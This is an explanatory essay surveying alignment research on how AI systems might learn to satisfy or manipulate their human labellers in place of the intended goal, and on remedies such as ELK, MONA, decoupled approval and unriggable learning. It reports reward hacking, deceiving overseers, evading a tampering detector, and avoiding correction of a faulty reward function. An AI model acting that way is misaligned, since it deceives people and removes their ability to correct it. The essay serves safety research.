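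A short list of natural categories would then probably include both strawberries and whatever User2 thinks is a strawberry. It would exclude many of the strange alternatives, but ten labels could no longer identify the right category. Both categories fit her labels whenever she is right, and her predictable mistakes fit only the second, which is the wrong one.

Strawberries may still have an advantage, because they help to explain the behavior of farmers, birds, cooks and supermarkets as well as User2's. If an AI used shorter descriptions for the concepts it needed most often, "strawberry" might be easier to point to than "what User2 would accept".

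This advantage could disappear with the goals that are hardest to put into words. Knowing what people approve of helps to predict what they buy, how they vote and what they write, so any AI trained on human behavior will have many uses for it. Knowing what would really be good for them may help much less. If so, "what people approve of" would be the more natural category, and an AI that looked for natural categories would be more likely to choose it.

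## Can better examples or a different learner single out the intended goal?

If "what people approve of" is as natural a category as the one the teachers have in mind, the designers will have to take extra steps to exclude it. The least disruptive options are to keep the same judges and change either the examples they judge or the way the AI learns from them.

The reader who replied to *Stable Pointers to Value II* thought this might be enough, perhaps with more human-like concepts and a better understanding of reference. Demski concluded that fixing failures of this sort means changing the feedback, though it seemed to him too that there should be some way to explain the mistake to the system and leave its feedback much as it was.

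### Labels from someone who knows more

Negative examples can teach a classifier to reject a video of a bridge, because the person labelling it knows that it is a video. They don't help with a fake that fools her, such as a convincing wax strawberry, because she would label it as positive.

The teachers could let User1 give the label instead. He bought the wax strawberry, so he can mark it negative even though User2 would have pressed her button. That label would rule out "whatever looks like a strawberry to User2" as the AI's goal. A comment under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for solutions to its vault problem, summarises a similar plan in which a person operates the vault during training, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels each scene with what really happened.

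The objection is that the model could learn to predict an observer cleverer than the operator. This observer would see through every trick the operator could think of, so the model would match all the labels. But the AI might later find tricks that fooled even this observer. Similarly, an AI taught by User1 could aim for whatever he would call a strawberry. That goal is safer because far fewer objects satisfy it, but it still depends on somebody's judgement.

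More negative examples can't rule out the hypothesis that the goal is to get people to label things as positive. Every negative example is something the labeller labelled negative, as that hypothesis predicts, no matter who the labeller is.

### Imaginary worlds with nobody watching

Demski suggested having people judge both the situations the AI has met and its hypotheses about its goal. In one version, the AI makes up examples for people to classify, including some set in worlds where nobody is evaluating bridges.

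Suppose the AI describes a sturdy bridge on a planet without people, and a teacher says that it counts. The goal then can't be "situations that people recorded and labelled", because nobody in that world recorded anything. The example also rules out goals that need someone to look at the bridge or press a button. An AI could still treat a list of every description its teachers had accepted as its goal, but it would reject the next good bridge they described, which would expose the error.

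The imaginary examples rule out the versions of the labelling hypothesis that need a living labeller, but they leave a serious gap because they don't rule out the goal "things that would make an evaluator say yes", which flashing lights in an empty world would satisfy. That goal still fits an imaginary example because a real teacher read the description and said yes.

Unlike a photograph, a description can mention what a camera would miss. The AI could describe a world that is empty except for a display that would convince any visitor there was a bridge, and add that there is no bridge. The teacher would say no, although she would have said yes if she had seen the display. Her answer rules out "things that would get a yes on sight" as the goal but leaves "situations whose description would get a yes", which is much closer to the intended goal if the descriptions are complete and accurate.

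Such descriptions are difficult to get. The AI may represent the scene in terms that no person understands, so it would have to translate them, a problem Demski calls "its own pandora's box". If the AI chose descriptions for their effect on the teacher, it could leave out the display.

### Asking which concept people meant

People would have fewer examples to judge if the AI asked only about cases that its training examples left ambiguous. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They illustrate it with a parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to detect brightness. A better learner would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under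 clouds and ask people how to classify one.

One method is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits its examples and answers only when they all agree. For a bright photo of an American tank, the "tank type" and "brightness" hypotheses give different labels, so the learner reports that it doesn't know and a person supplies the label. Under certain conditions, the learner asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. But one of its hypotheses has to be correct, and in 2016 efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a short list.

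This method would pick the wrong goal in the strawberry example. If the learner showed User2 a realistic plastic strawberry to choose between "strawberry" and "whatever User2 accepts", her mistaken "yes" would make it discard "strawberry", the correct hypothesis. The method's guarantee would still hold, because the learner would have found the hypothesis that predicts the labels without error.

Because tests with real objects favour causes closer to the button, Arbital suggests that the AI ask in words instead. It could ask whether people want strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries, or it could describe a hypothetical case from several points of view. User2 can then say what she really wants, because the question tells her that the strawberry is plastic. If the AI showed her a plastic strawberry without telling her, it would be measuring how she reacts when she is fooled.

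An AI that asks about its goal can rule out any wrong goal that it thinks to ask about and describes fairly. But it also has to treat the answer as information about its goal. If it learned only which answers people approve of, it could choose questions that get approving answers. Steiner's toy AI, which learns its goal only from labelled situations, would need a redesign to use such an answer.

### Staying close to the examples

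An AI could also avoid ambiguous cases, which Arbital calls conservatism. If the teachers always bought their strawberries at the supermarket, a conservative AI would go to the same supermarket and buy the same brand. It wouldn't build a plastic strawberry or a robot that presses the button, because neither resembles anything in its examples. The AI might still hold the labelling hypothesis, but it would act only where that hypothesis and the intended concept agree.

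It is hard to say how closely a new case must match the examples. Taylor and colleagues imagine teaching an AI to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. If its concept is too broad, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap. It may also refuse to make any if its concept is too narrow, since it can't copy an existing screwdriver perfectly. Training a second network to spot the AI's imitations could also lead it to make none, because it might not have the right shade of paint for a convincing copy. One answer is to accept only cases that an ambiguity-detection method classifies as clearly positive.

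Conservatism has only minor drawbacks when people already know a good way to do the task. The AI might miss a better strawberry from a farm, and it would need new instructions if the supermarket closed. Conservatism is a much bigger problem when the task is to cure a disease that nobody has cured, because there are no successful examples to stay close to. People would want a capable AI for such a task because it might think of something new.

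The result also depends on how the AI measures closeness. A printed picture of a sandwich is very close to a real sandwich if the AI compares camera images. Taylor and colleagues propose starting from a state of the world, *G*, in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, for instance because a person put it there while the AI watched. The AI then scores any other state *S* by its distance from *G*:

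*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖.

Here φ reduces a detailed state to a few numbers, and the AI chooses φ so that these numbers help predict what it would observe after various actions. Suppose the AI puts a picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks a person into pressing the button. The immediate observations match those from a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is only a picture, so φ should give the two states different numbers. It should also distinguish a plastic strawberry from a real one, since they would look different when cut open.

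A delusion box, which replaces all of the AI's observations, is harder to exclude because no later observation would reveal it. Taylor and colleagues propose looking at the moment before the AI enters the box. At that point it could still turn back and see that there was no sandwich, so φ should place this moment far from a state with a real sandwich. If φ can change only slowly, it must place the state inside the box close to the moment before it, and therefore also far from the state with a real sandwich.

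This is promising because it relies on people's judgement only once, when they identify *G*, and they can choose a case where they are sure. But Taylor and colleagues presented it as an idea that still needed a formal version and experiments. It also has the same drawback as conservatism when nobody can produce a *G*.

### Smiling faces with captions

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant to let an AI go beyond its examples safely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a toy case in which an AI learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face is captioned "happy" and every other face "sad", so the AI doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the caption. If it later becomes able to edit captions, it can write "happy" on a face that isn't smiling.

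At that point, Armstrong wants the AI to notice that two features it had treated as one no longer match, produce a separate rule for each, and ask a person to choose. One answer about an unsmiling face captioned "happy" would settle which rule people meant, so they wouldn't have to label every such picture.

To do this, the AI has to know which features to separate. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also distinguish the pictures. If the AI then sees unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately. New unlabelled observations can therefore help the AI work out which rules to consider.

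Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, describes a test based on the faces in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. An algorithm gets labelled pictures in which expression and caption always match, plus unlabelled pictures with all four combinations. It must learn one classifier for expressions and another for captions. An algorithm that behaves mostly at random can score 0.75 out of 1. A reader of the post cited a score of 0.92 for the company's own method, apparently when expression and caption conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled pictures.

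The company compared its method with DivDis, from Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis learns several hypotheses that fit the training data but make different predictions on new inputs, then uses a few labels to choose one. On celebrity photos, where two attributes always went together during training, DivDis beat earlier methods in all but one setting.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* also gives a formula for how many randomly chosen new examples people need to label:

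*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) ÷ Δ².

*N* is the number of hypotheses, δ is the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best hypothesis and the next best. With two hypotheses and a 5% chance of a wrong choice, about 35 labels are enough if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points. If they differ by two points, the formula gives about 21,900 labels.

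If 2% of User2's labels are wrong in predictable ways, the labelling hypothesis should match the labels two percentage points more often than "strawberry" does. The method chooses the hypothesis that best matches the labels, so more labels would make it more certain to choose the wrong one.

Recent work has made it easier to separate features that always occur together. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that earlier methods often relied on some labelled exceptions. Without exceptions, the examples can't determine the right rule, so the researchers propose learning a set of concepts that all fit the examples. Scimeca et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, used an image generator to create the missing combinations. Its training images showed the features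 together, but at some stages of training it could combine them in new ways. They used the generated images to make a group of classifiers disagree, and report that this removed the dependence on misleading cues without extra labels.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tackles the same problem in models that have already had general training, and reports better results than previous methods on realistic tasks. However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that combining results from different kinds of unfamiliar examples into one average score can hide the cases where a model relies on the wrong feature.

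None of these results shows that the methods would exclude the labelling hypothesis. A caption matches an expression only because someone arranged the pictures that way, whereas User2's judgement causes the label. Also, a person whom the AI asks about a smiling face captioned "sad" can see both features and knows which one she meant. If it shows her a perfect plastic strawberry instead, she can't tell that it is plastic, so the AI has to tell her or let her cut it open.

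Armstrong told AXRP that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. For example, an AI shown videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make more videos. Armstrong hopes that designers can rule out this kind of answer, and that the next best explanation will be close to what they meant. Real people who are sometimes happy explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

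He calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proved. If he is right, people would need only a reliable way to recognise and delete the labelling hypothesis, not examples that count against it. He suggests a formal definition of wireheading might help. But a definition based on controlling a signal would miss an AI that builds lights in an empty world, so the definition would have to cover hypothetical labels too.

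### Penalising the wrong answer

Arbital discusses a similar way to exclude the labelling hypothesis. Designers could forbid the rule for "strawberry" from using the AI's model of User2 or of anything that might press the button. The concern there is that the AI might bring the same rule back in another form, by describing the object on the pedestal with physical properties so complicated that together they amount to a model of User2's reactions. Limiting how complicated the concept can become once the AI has learned it well enough might prevent this.

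The Alignment Research Center tried to work out such restrictions for the vault. The direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well if people make no labeling mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a training penalty that would be larger for the human simulator. They considered five penalties and, for each, described a possible AI that would defeat it.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it should count against the human simulator | How it could fail |
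|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason | The AI's own model is so large that translating it is more complicated than imitating a person |
| Computation time | The simulator has to run that model to answer even one question | Imitating people is quick, while translating means consulting much of a huge model |
| Use of "downstream" variables | The simulator needs the predicted video, which the AI works out last | The AI can tell what people will believe before it knows what is true |
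| Working with many prediction models | The simulator only needs the video, so it could give plausible answers with many different models | The simulator memorises one model and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | The simulator works out which answers will look consistent |

The complexity penalty fails because imitating a person takes a fixed amount of description, however advanced the AI becomes, while the description needed to translate the AI's concepts into human ones has no obvious limit. If the AI represents the world as atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a person in the room. If the AI used a still more fundamental physics, the translation would need another layer.

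A careful robber is the clearest example of how the penalty on downstream variables fails. He first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if he can do it undetected. The AI can already predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but it hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could output "safe" at this point.

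Christiano and colleagues had more hope for the penalty on computation time. They couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions that would take a lot of computation to answer by imitating people and little to answer by translating. They also called their argument against the consistency penalty far from conclusive. All five counterexamples describe AIs that could exist, but they don't show how often training would produce one. The Center was looking for a method that would work in every case it could imagine, so a penalty that failed this test might still help in practice.

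But a penalty of fixed size isn't enough if people make predictable mistakes. Like the extra bits in the earlier calculation, the penalty doesn't grow with the number of labels, so with enough labels the human simulator's better fit would outweigh it.

### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose something better. A proposal could win if it survived every counterexample already published, even if the Center could think of a new one. According to *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, though it had offered up to $50,000 for a sufficiently promising new idea. It also awarded 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, bringing the total to $274,000.

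Most of the proposals resembled ideas the Center had already considered, and it published counterexamples to all the main types. One winner suggested penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In an imagined series of robberies, the thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. The human simulator reports every theft until the picture goes up between two frames, then suddenly answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator reports the theft every time. But the penalty works only if the AI represents similar scenes in similar ways. If the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

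Other winners proposed starting with a simple AI, for which honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and updating the reporter as the AI improved. Each update would be small, so staying honest might always be easier than switching to imitation. The Alignment Research Center answered that the AI might develop a new way of making predictions. The reporter would then have to learn a new translation from scratch, and imitating people could be easier.

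Demski also won a prize for proposing to alter the AI's internal state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, for example so that it said the diamond was gone. The AI would then rerun its prediction, and people would check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense together. The Center replied that a dishonest reporter could detect the alteration, work out which imaginary situation it represented, and answer as a person would if asked about that situation. As with Demski's worlds without labellers, people would still be judging the answers, and the reporter could still learn to give the ones they expected.

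## Can the feedback be arranged so that influencing the labeller gains nothing?

Demski thought it necessary to change what people judge or how the AI uses their answers. Such a change could remove the incentive to manipulate, so that fooling or pressuring User2 no longer helps the AI. It could also correct a goal that the AI has learned wrongly, but it might do the first without the second. An AI that has come to count wax strawberries as strawberries may have no reason to influence anybody, but it will still put a wax strawberry on the pedestal.

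### The easy problem of wireheading

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. Dewey's agents avoid this by judging each plan with their current reward function.

The difference between these agents and ordinary reinforcement learners can be written as two sums. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and Θₜ the reward function that the agent will have at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the first sum below, while an agent that is choosing at time *k* with its present function maximises the second:

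Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. For the ordinary agent, one such path runs from an action through the later reward function to the later reward. That path disappears when the agent scores future states with its present reward function.

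The agent can still have an indirect incentive to interfere with the feedback. A new reward function would change its later actions, and those actions might be bad by its current function, so the agent may protect that function from correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid-world agent whose faulty function rewards it for collecting rocks instead of diamonds. A user will correct the function if the agent walks past them, but the agent can avoid the user or change the settings itself.

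| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the reward it expects to receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| It uses its present function and considers how a new one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its present function and plans as if that function will go on controlling its actions | Walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

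Only the third agent ends up with the right goal, which it gets from a user who knows the task and states it correctly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

### The hard problem

Judging plans with the agent's current reward function doesn't help if that function refers to people the agent can influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and tries to raise the satisfaction they report. The assistant might gradually change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. It doesn't have to change its reward function, because that function already gives a high score to a future in which the user is satisfied.

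Any agent that tries to do what people like needs some definition of how much they like a plan, and it can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Adding a second overseer gives the agent another person to manipulate, such as User3, who has an override button in Arbital's strawberry example.

### Asking the present overseer

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how its present overseer would rate each possible action, and takes the one with the highest estimate. It doesn't choose actions for their effect on later ratings.

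Suppose an AI could show User2 a display that would make her press the button. An AI that wanted the button press would show it to her. But if someone described the plan to User2 today, she would object, so an approval-directed agent with an accurate model of her would reject the plan. Demski sees a parallel with the easy problem, because her present judgement takes the place of the present reward function.

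This works only if the agent predicts what User2 would say about a full description of the plan. If it instead predicts how she would react to seeing the display, it repeats the mistake in the labelling hypothesis.

Demski names two difficulties. Designers need a reason to trust the learned model of the person's judgement, and the agent has to compete with systems that gain an advantage by planning ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains why neither is easy to avoid. A useful AI might need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, described in terms that nobody understands, so a real person couldn't inspect them all. The AI therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, which may be wrong. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, its plans may also involve ideas its overseer doesn't understand, so even a faithful imitation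 of the overseer can't evaluate them.

Arbital's *Act based agents* is more optimistic about both difficulties. It argues that even a poor model of people should predict that they don't want the AI to kill them. A roughly correct model would lead the AI to ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and the answers would improve the model. If this is right, approval direction could correct a wrongly learned goal as well as remove the incentive to influence the labeller. But the argument depends on the first model being roughly correct, and an AI that has learned to predict reactions to a display might not have such a model.

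According to the page, these agents have only as much foresight as their users, and this limit is part of what makes them robust. Users could get help from other AI systems, delegate decisions to people they trust, or take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. This would work as long as people's abilities stayed close enough to the AI's for them to follow its reasons. The page presents it as a temporary arrangement.

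### A person who is proud of being honest

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents would work well, but he thinks people sometimes behave like such agents. He imagines Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and if he tricked Hugh into thinking he was honest, Hugh would be impressed. But when Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the plan now, he imagines Hugh being appalled. That makes the plan feel bad to Alex, so he is less likely to carry it out.

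Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be. He argues that it differs from planning to win approval, because people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

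The analogy is useful because it suggests that a capable mind can want someone's approval without wanting to get it by deception, but it doesn't show that this motive is reliable. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design, and that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if something else mattered more to him than his pride.

The analogy also shows how a wrong goal could survive. Alex responds to his own idea of Hugh, and the real Hugh may not care about honesty at all. Similarly, an AI with a mistaken idea of its overseer could sincerely refuse to deceive her and still do things she would hate. A commenter under the post asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is really good. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work and had no alignment plan to offer.

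### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with far-sighted judgement (the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

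*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with *A*₁, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

*r*₁ + *A*₁

An action that makes later cheating possible therefore earns no reward from that cheating. It earns more reward only if the overseer thinks the action is a good idea when the AI takes it.

The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, some with the same answer every time, so that an inadequate program could pass. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had prompted the model to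 start out as a bad programmer, which makes the experiment less like normal training.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the new text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

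The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

In the two experiments with language models, both training methods used the same feedback, so their results differed because of how far training passed rewards back to earlier actions. But the overseer must not base approval on what an action goes on to cause. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the lending decision and used the result as the approval score. The model being trained soon began hiding nationality in its summaries again.

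Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by making a person think the action will turn out well. MONA can't prevent flattery in a single reply, or stop an AI from placing a plastic strawberry in front of User2 if that takes only one step. She would mistakenly say "yes", and training would strengthen whatever led the AI to place the strawberry there.

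MONA also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game and later proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for present systems. They also note that a model that already has its own goals might pursue a long scheme its training never rewarded.

### Getting feedback from somewhere else

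A different approach is to stop the agent's actions from affecting the feedback about those actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. An ordinary robot gets feedback about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts the false score. With decoupled feedback, the robot can also get feedback about the shower while it is in the kitchen, where its sensor works.

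The robot can then provably learn the true rewards if it hears about each situation from a place that its designers know is safe. If they know of no such place, but feedback is wrong in at most *q* places, the robot needs to hear about each situation from more than 2*q* places and take a majority vote. For example, if two places may be faulty, five are enough, because at least three will give the correct answer.

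The vote corrects errors that depend on where the robot is when it gets the feedback, but not errors that the judge makes everywhere. If User2 mistakes a wax strawberry for a real one, she will call it real in both the kitchen and the control room, and the vote will be unanimous. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling irrational or mistaken people probably requires different assumptions.

Uesato and colleagues developed a version called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent uses its current strategy to choose two actions independently. It carries out one, asks its overseer about the other, and learns only from the overseer's answer.

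Suppose an overseer gives 5 points for fetching a strawberry and 0 for pressing a tampering button, but each press adds 10 points to the next score. An ordinary agent receives 10 points for pressing and 5 for fetching, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes. If it presses half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the scores for both actions. Fetching then averages 10 points and pressing 5, so the agent learns to fetch.

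The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's feedback, so an agent could raise its score by moving a block. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from accurate rewards.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
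| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sighted approval alone removed most of the tampering. Those agents didn't seek out the blocks, but they moved blocks they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways to train an agent, and with policy gradients the tampering rate matched that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

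The detector shows the risk of relying on penalties. It caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval is guaranteed to work only if tampering changes the score for every question by the same amount. The guarantee fails if an action raises the score only for questions about that action, as when an AI persuades people that persuasion by AIs is good. The experiment also used an accurate simulated overseer, so there were no mistaken judgements for the method to correct. If a real overseer were fooled by wax, the agent would learn her mistake but would have no incentive to cause it.

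### A verdict that the agent can't change

An agent that is still learning its goal may prefer to learn one that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, define two conditions meant to prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if no choice of actions changes the reward function that the agent expects to learn, on average:

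E[*R* | policy 1] = E[*R* | policy 2], for every pair of policies and from any point in the process.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent's observations only help it find out those facts. If *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, and *w* stands for each way the world might be, then

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) P(*w* | *h*), summed over every *w*.

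Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent she asks tells her. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be one, and being a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who wants that. How much she can gain by choosing which parent to ask first depends on what each would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if she asks her mother | Chance of "banker" if she asks her father | Type of process |
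|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Unrelated things, with each answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but she can influence it |
| "Banker" from her mother and "doctor" from her father | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses her own goal by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, she can't make "banker" more likely, but when her parents disagree, her choice of parent still determines the answer. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid where the father stood closer than the mother. The agent asked the father because that took fewer steps, although the experimenters had decided that the mother's answer was the right one. The agent expected an average reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard.

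Another agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking them. Until it asked, its goal counted as half "become a banker", so it went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but actually earned −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues can make any such process uninfluenceable by having it refer to a situation the agent can't affect. Suppose people tell an AI to follow the instructions somebody will put in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could then write the instructions itself. If people instead tell it to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

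This removes the incentive to influence the verdict but doesn't improve the verdict itself. If the labels people would have given without the AI still support the labelling hypothesis, the AI can learn that hypothesis from them and build the flashing lights. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get a lot right in advance. They would even have to define "asking" and "parent" for the agent, which brings back the problem of pointing at things in the world.

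### Feedback as evidence

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach that Steiner hoped to adapt for learning from examples, the agent treats what a person does as evidence of what they want. If it knows that a display would make User2 press the button regardless of what she wanted, then a press caused by the display is no evidence of what she wants. The agent therefore has no reason to show her the display, and it benefits from keeping her feedback informative. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might even interrogate people forcefully to learn more.

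Unlike the other methods, this one could in principle correct for the labeller's mistakes, but only if the agent has an accurate model of how people's actions relate to what they want. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that User2 wants strawberries or wants things that look like them. It shows her a plastic strawberry and she presses the button. If the AI allows for the plastic fooling her, the press is equally likely either way and the AI learns nothing. But if the AI assumes that she always knows what the object is and makes the wrong choice only 1% of the time, a press is 99 times as likely if she wants look-alikes. After two such presses, the AI puts the odds at 9,801 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal.

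More feedback wouldn't reveal that the model is faulty, because the agent never observes what people really want and so can't check its interpretation. Designers have to supply the model of people. One common choice assumes that people pursue their goals roughly rationally, which doesn't describe someone the agent has deceived. Everitt and colleagues found in 2017 that treating reward as evidence doesn't fully protect against the problem. In the worst case, an agent that did so performed as badly as one that maximised the reward it received, because it couldn't tell which of its observations were false.

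Cohen and colleagues likewise have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning and short-sighted agents, and about three other remedies: imitating people, avoiding risk, and quantilization, which makes an agent choose at random among good actions instead of always taking the best. They argue that an agent can't separate the message from what it refers to. This applies directly to a designer's model of people, since that model has to separate the two.

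An agent with a wrong model can also ignore a correction because it wrongly judges the correction uninformative. In later work, Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that treats feedback as evidence but doesn't resist when people change how it learns. If the learning went wrong, people could switch the learning off and leave the agent with a fixed reward function that they could edit. But they would have to notice the problem first, and User2 wouldn't notice that a convincing strawberry was made of wax.
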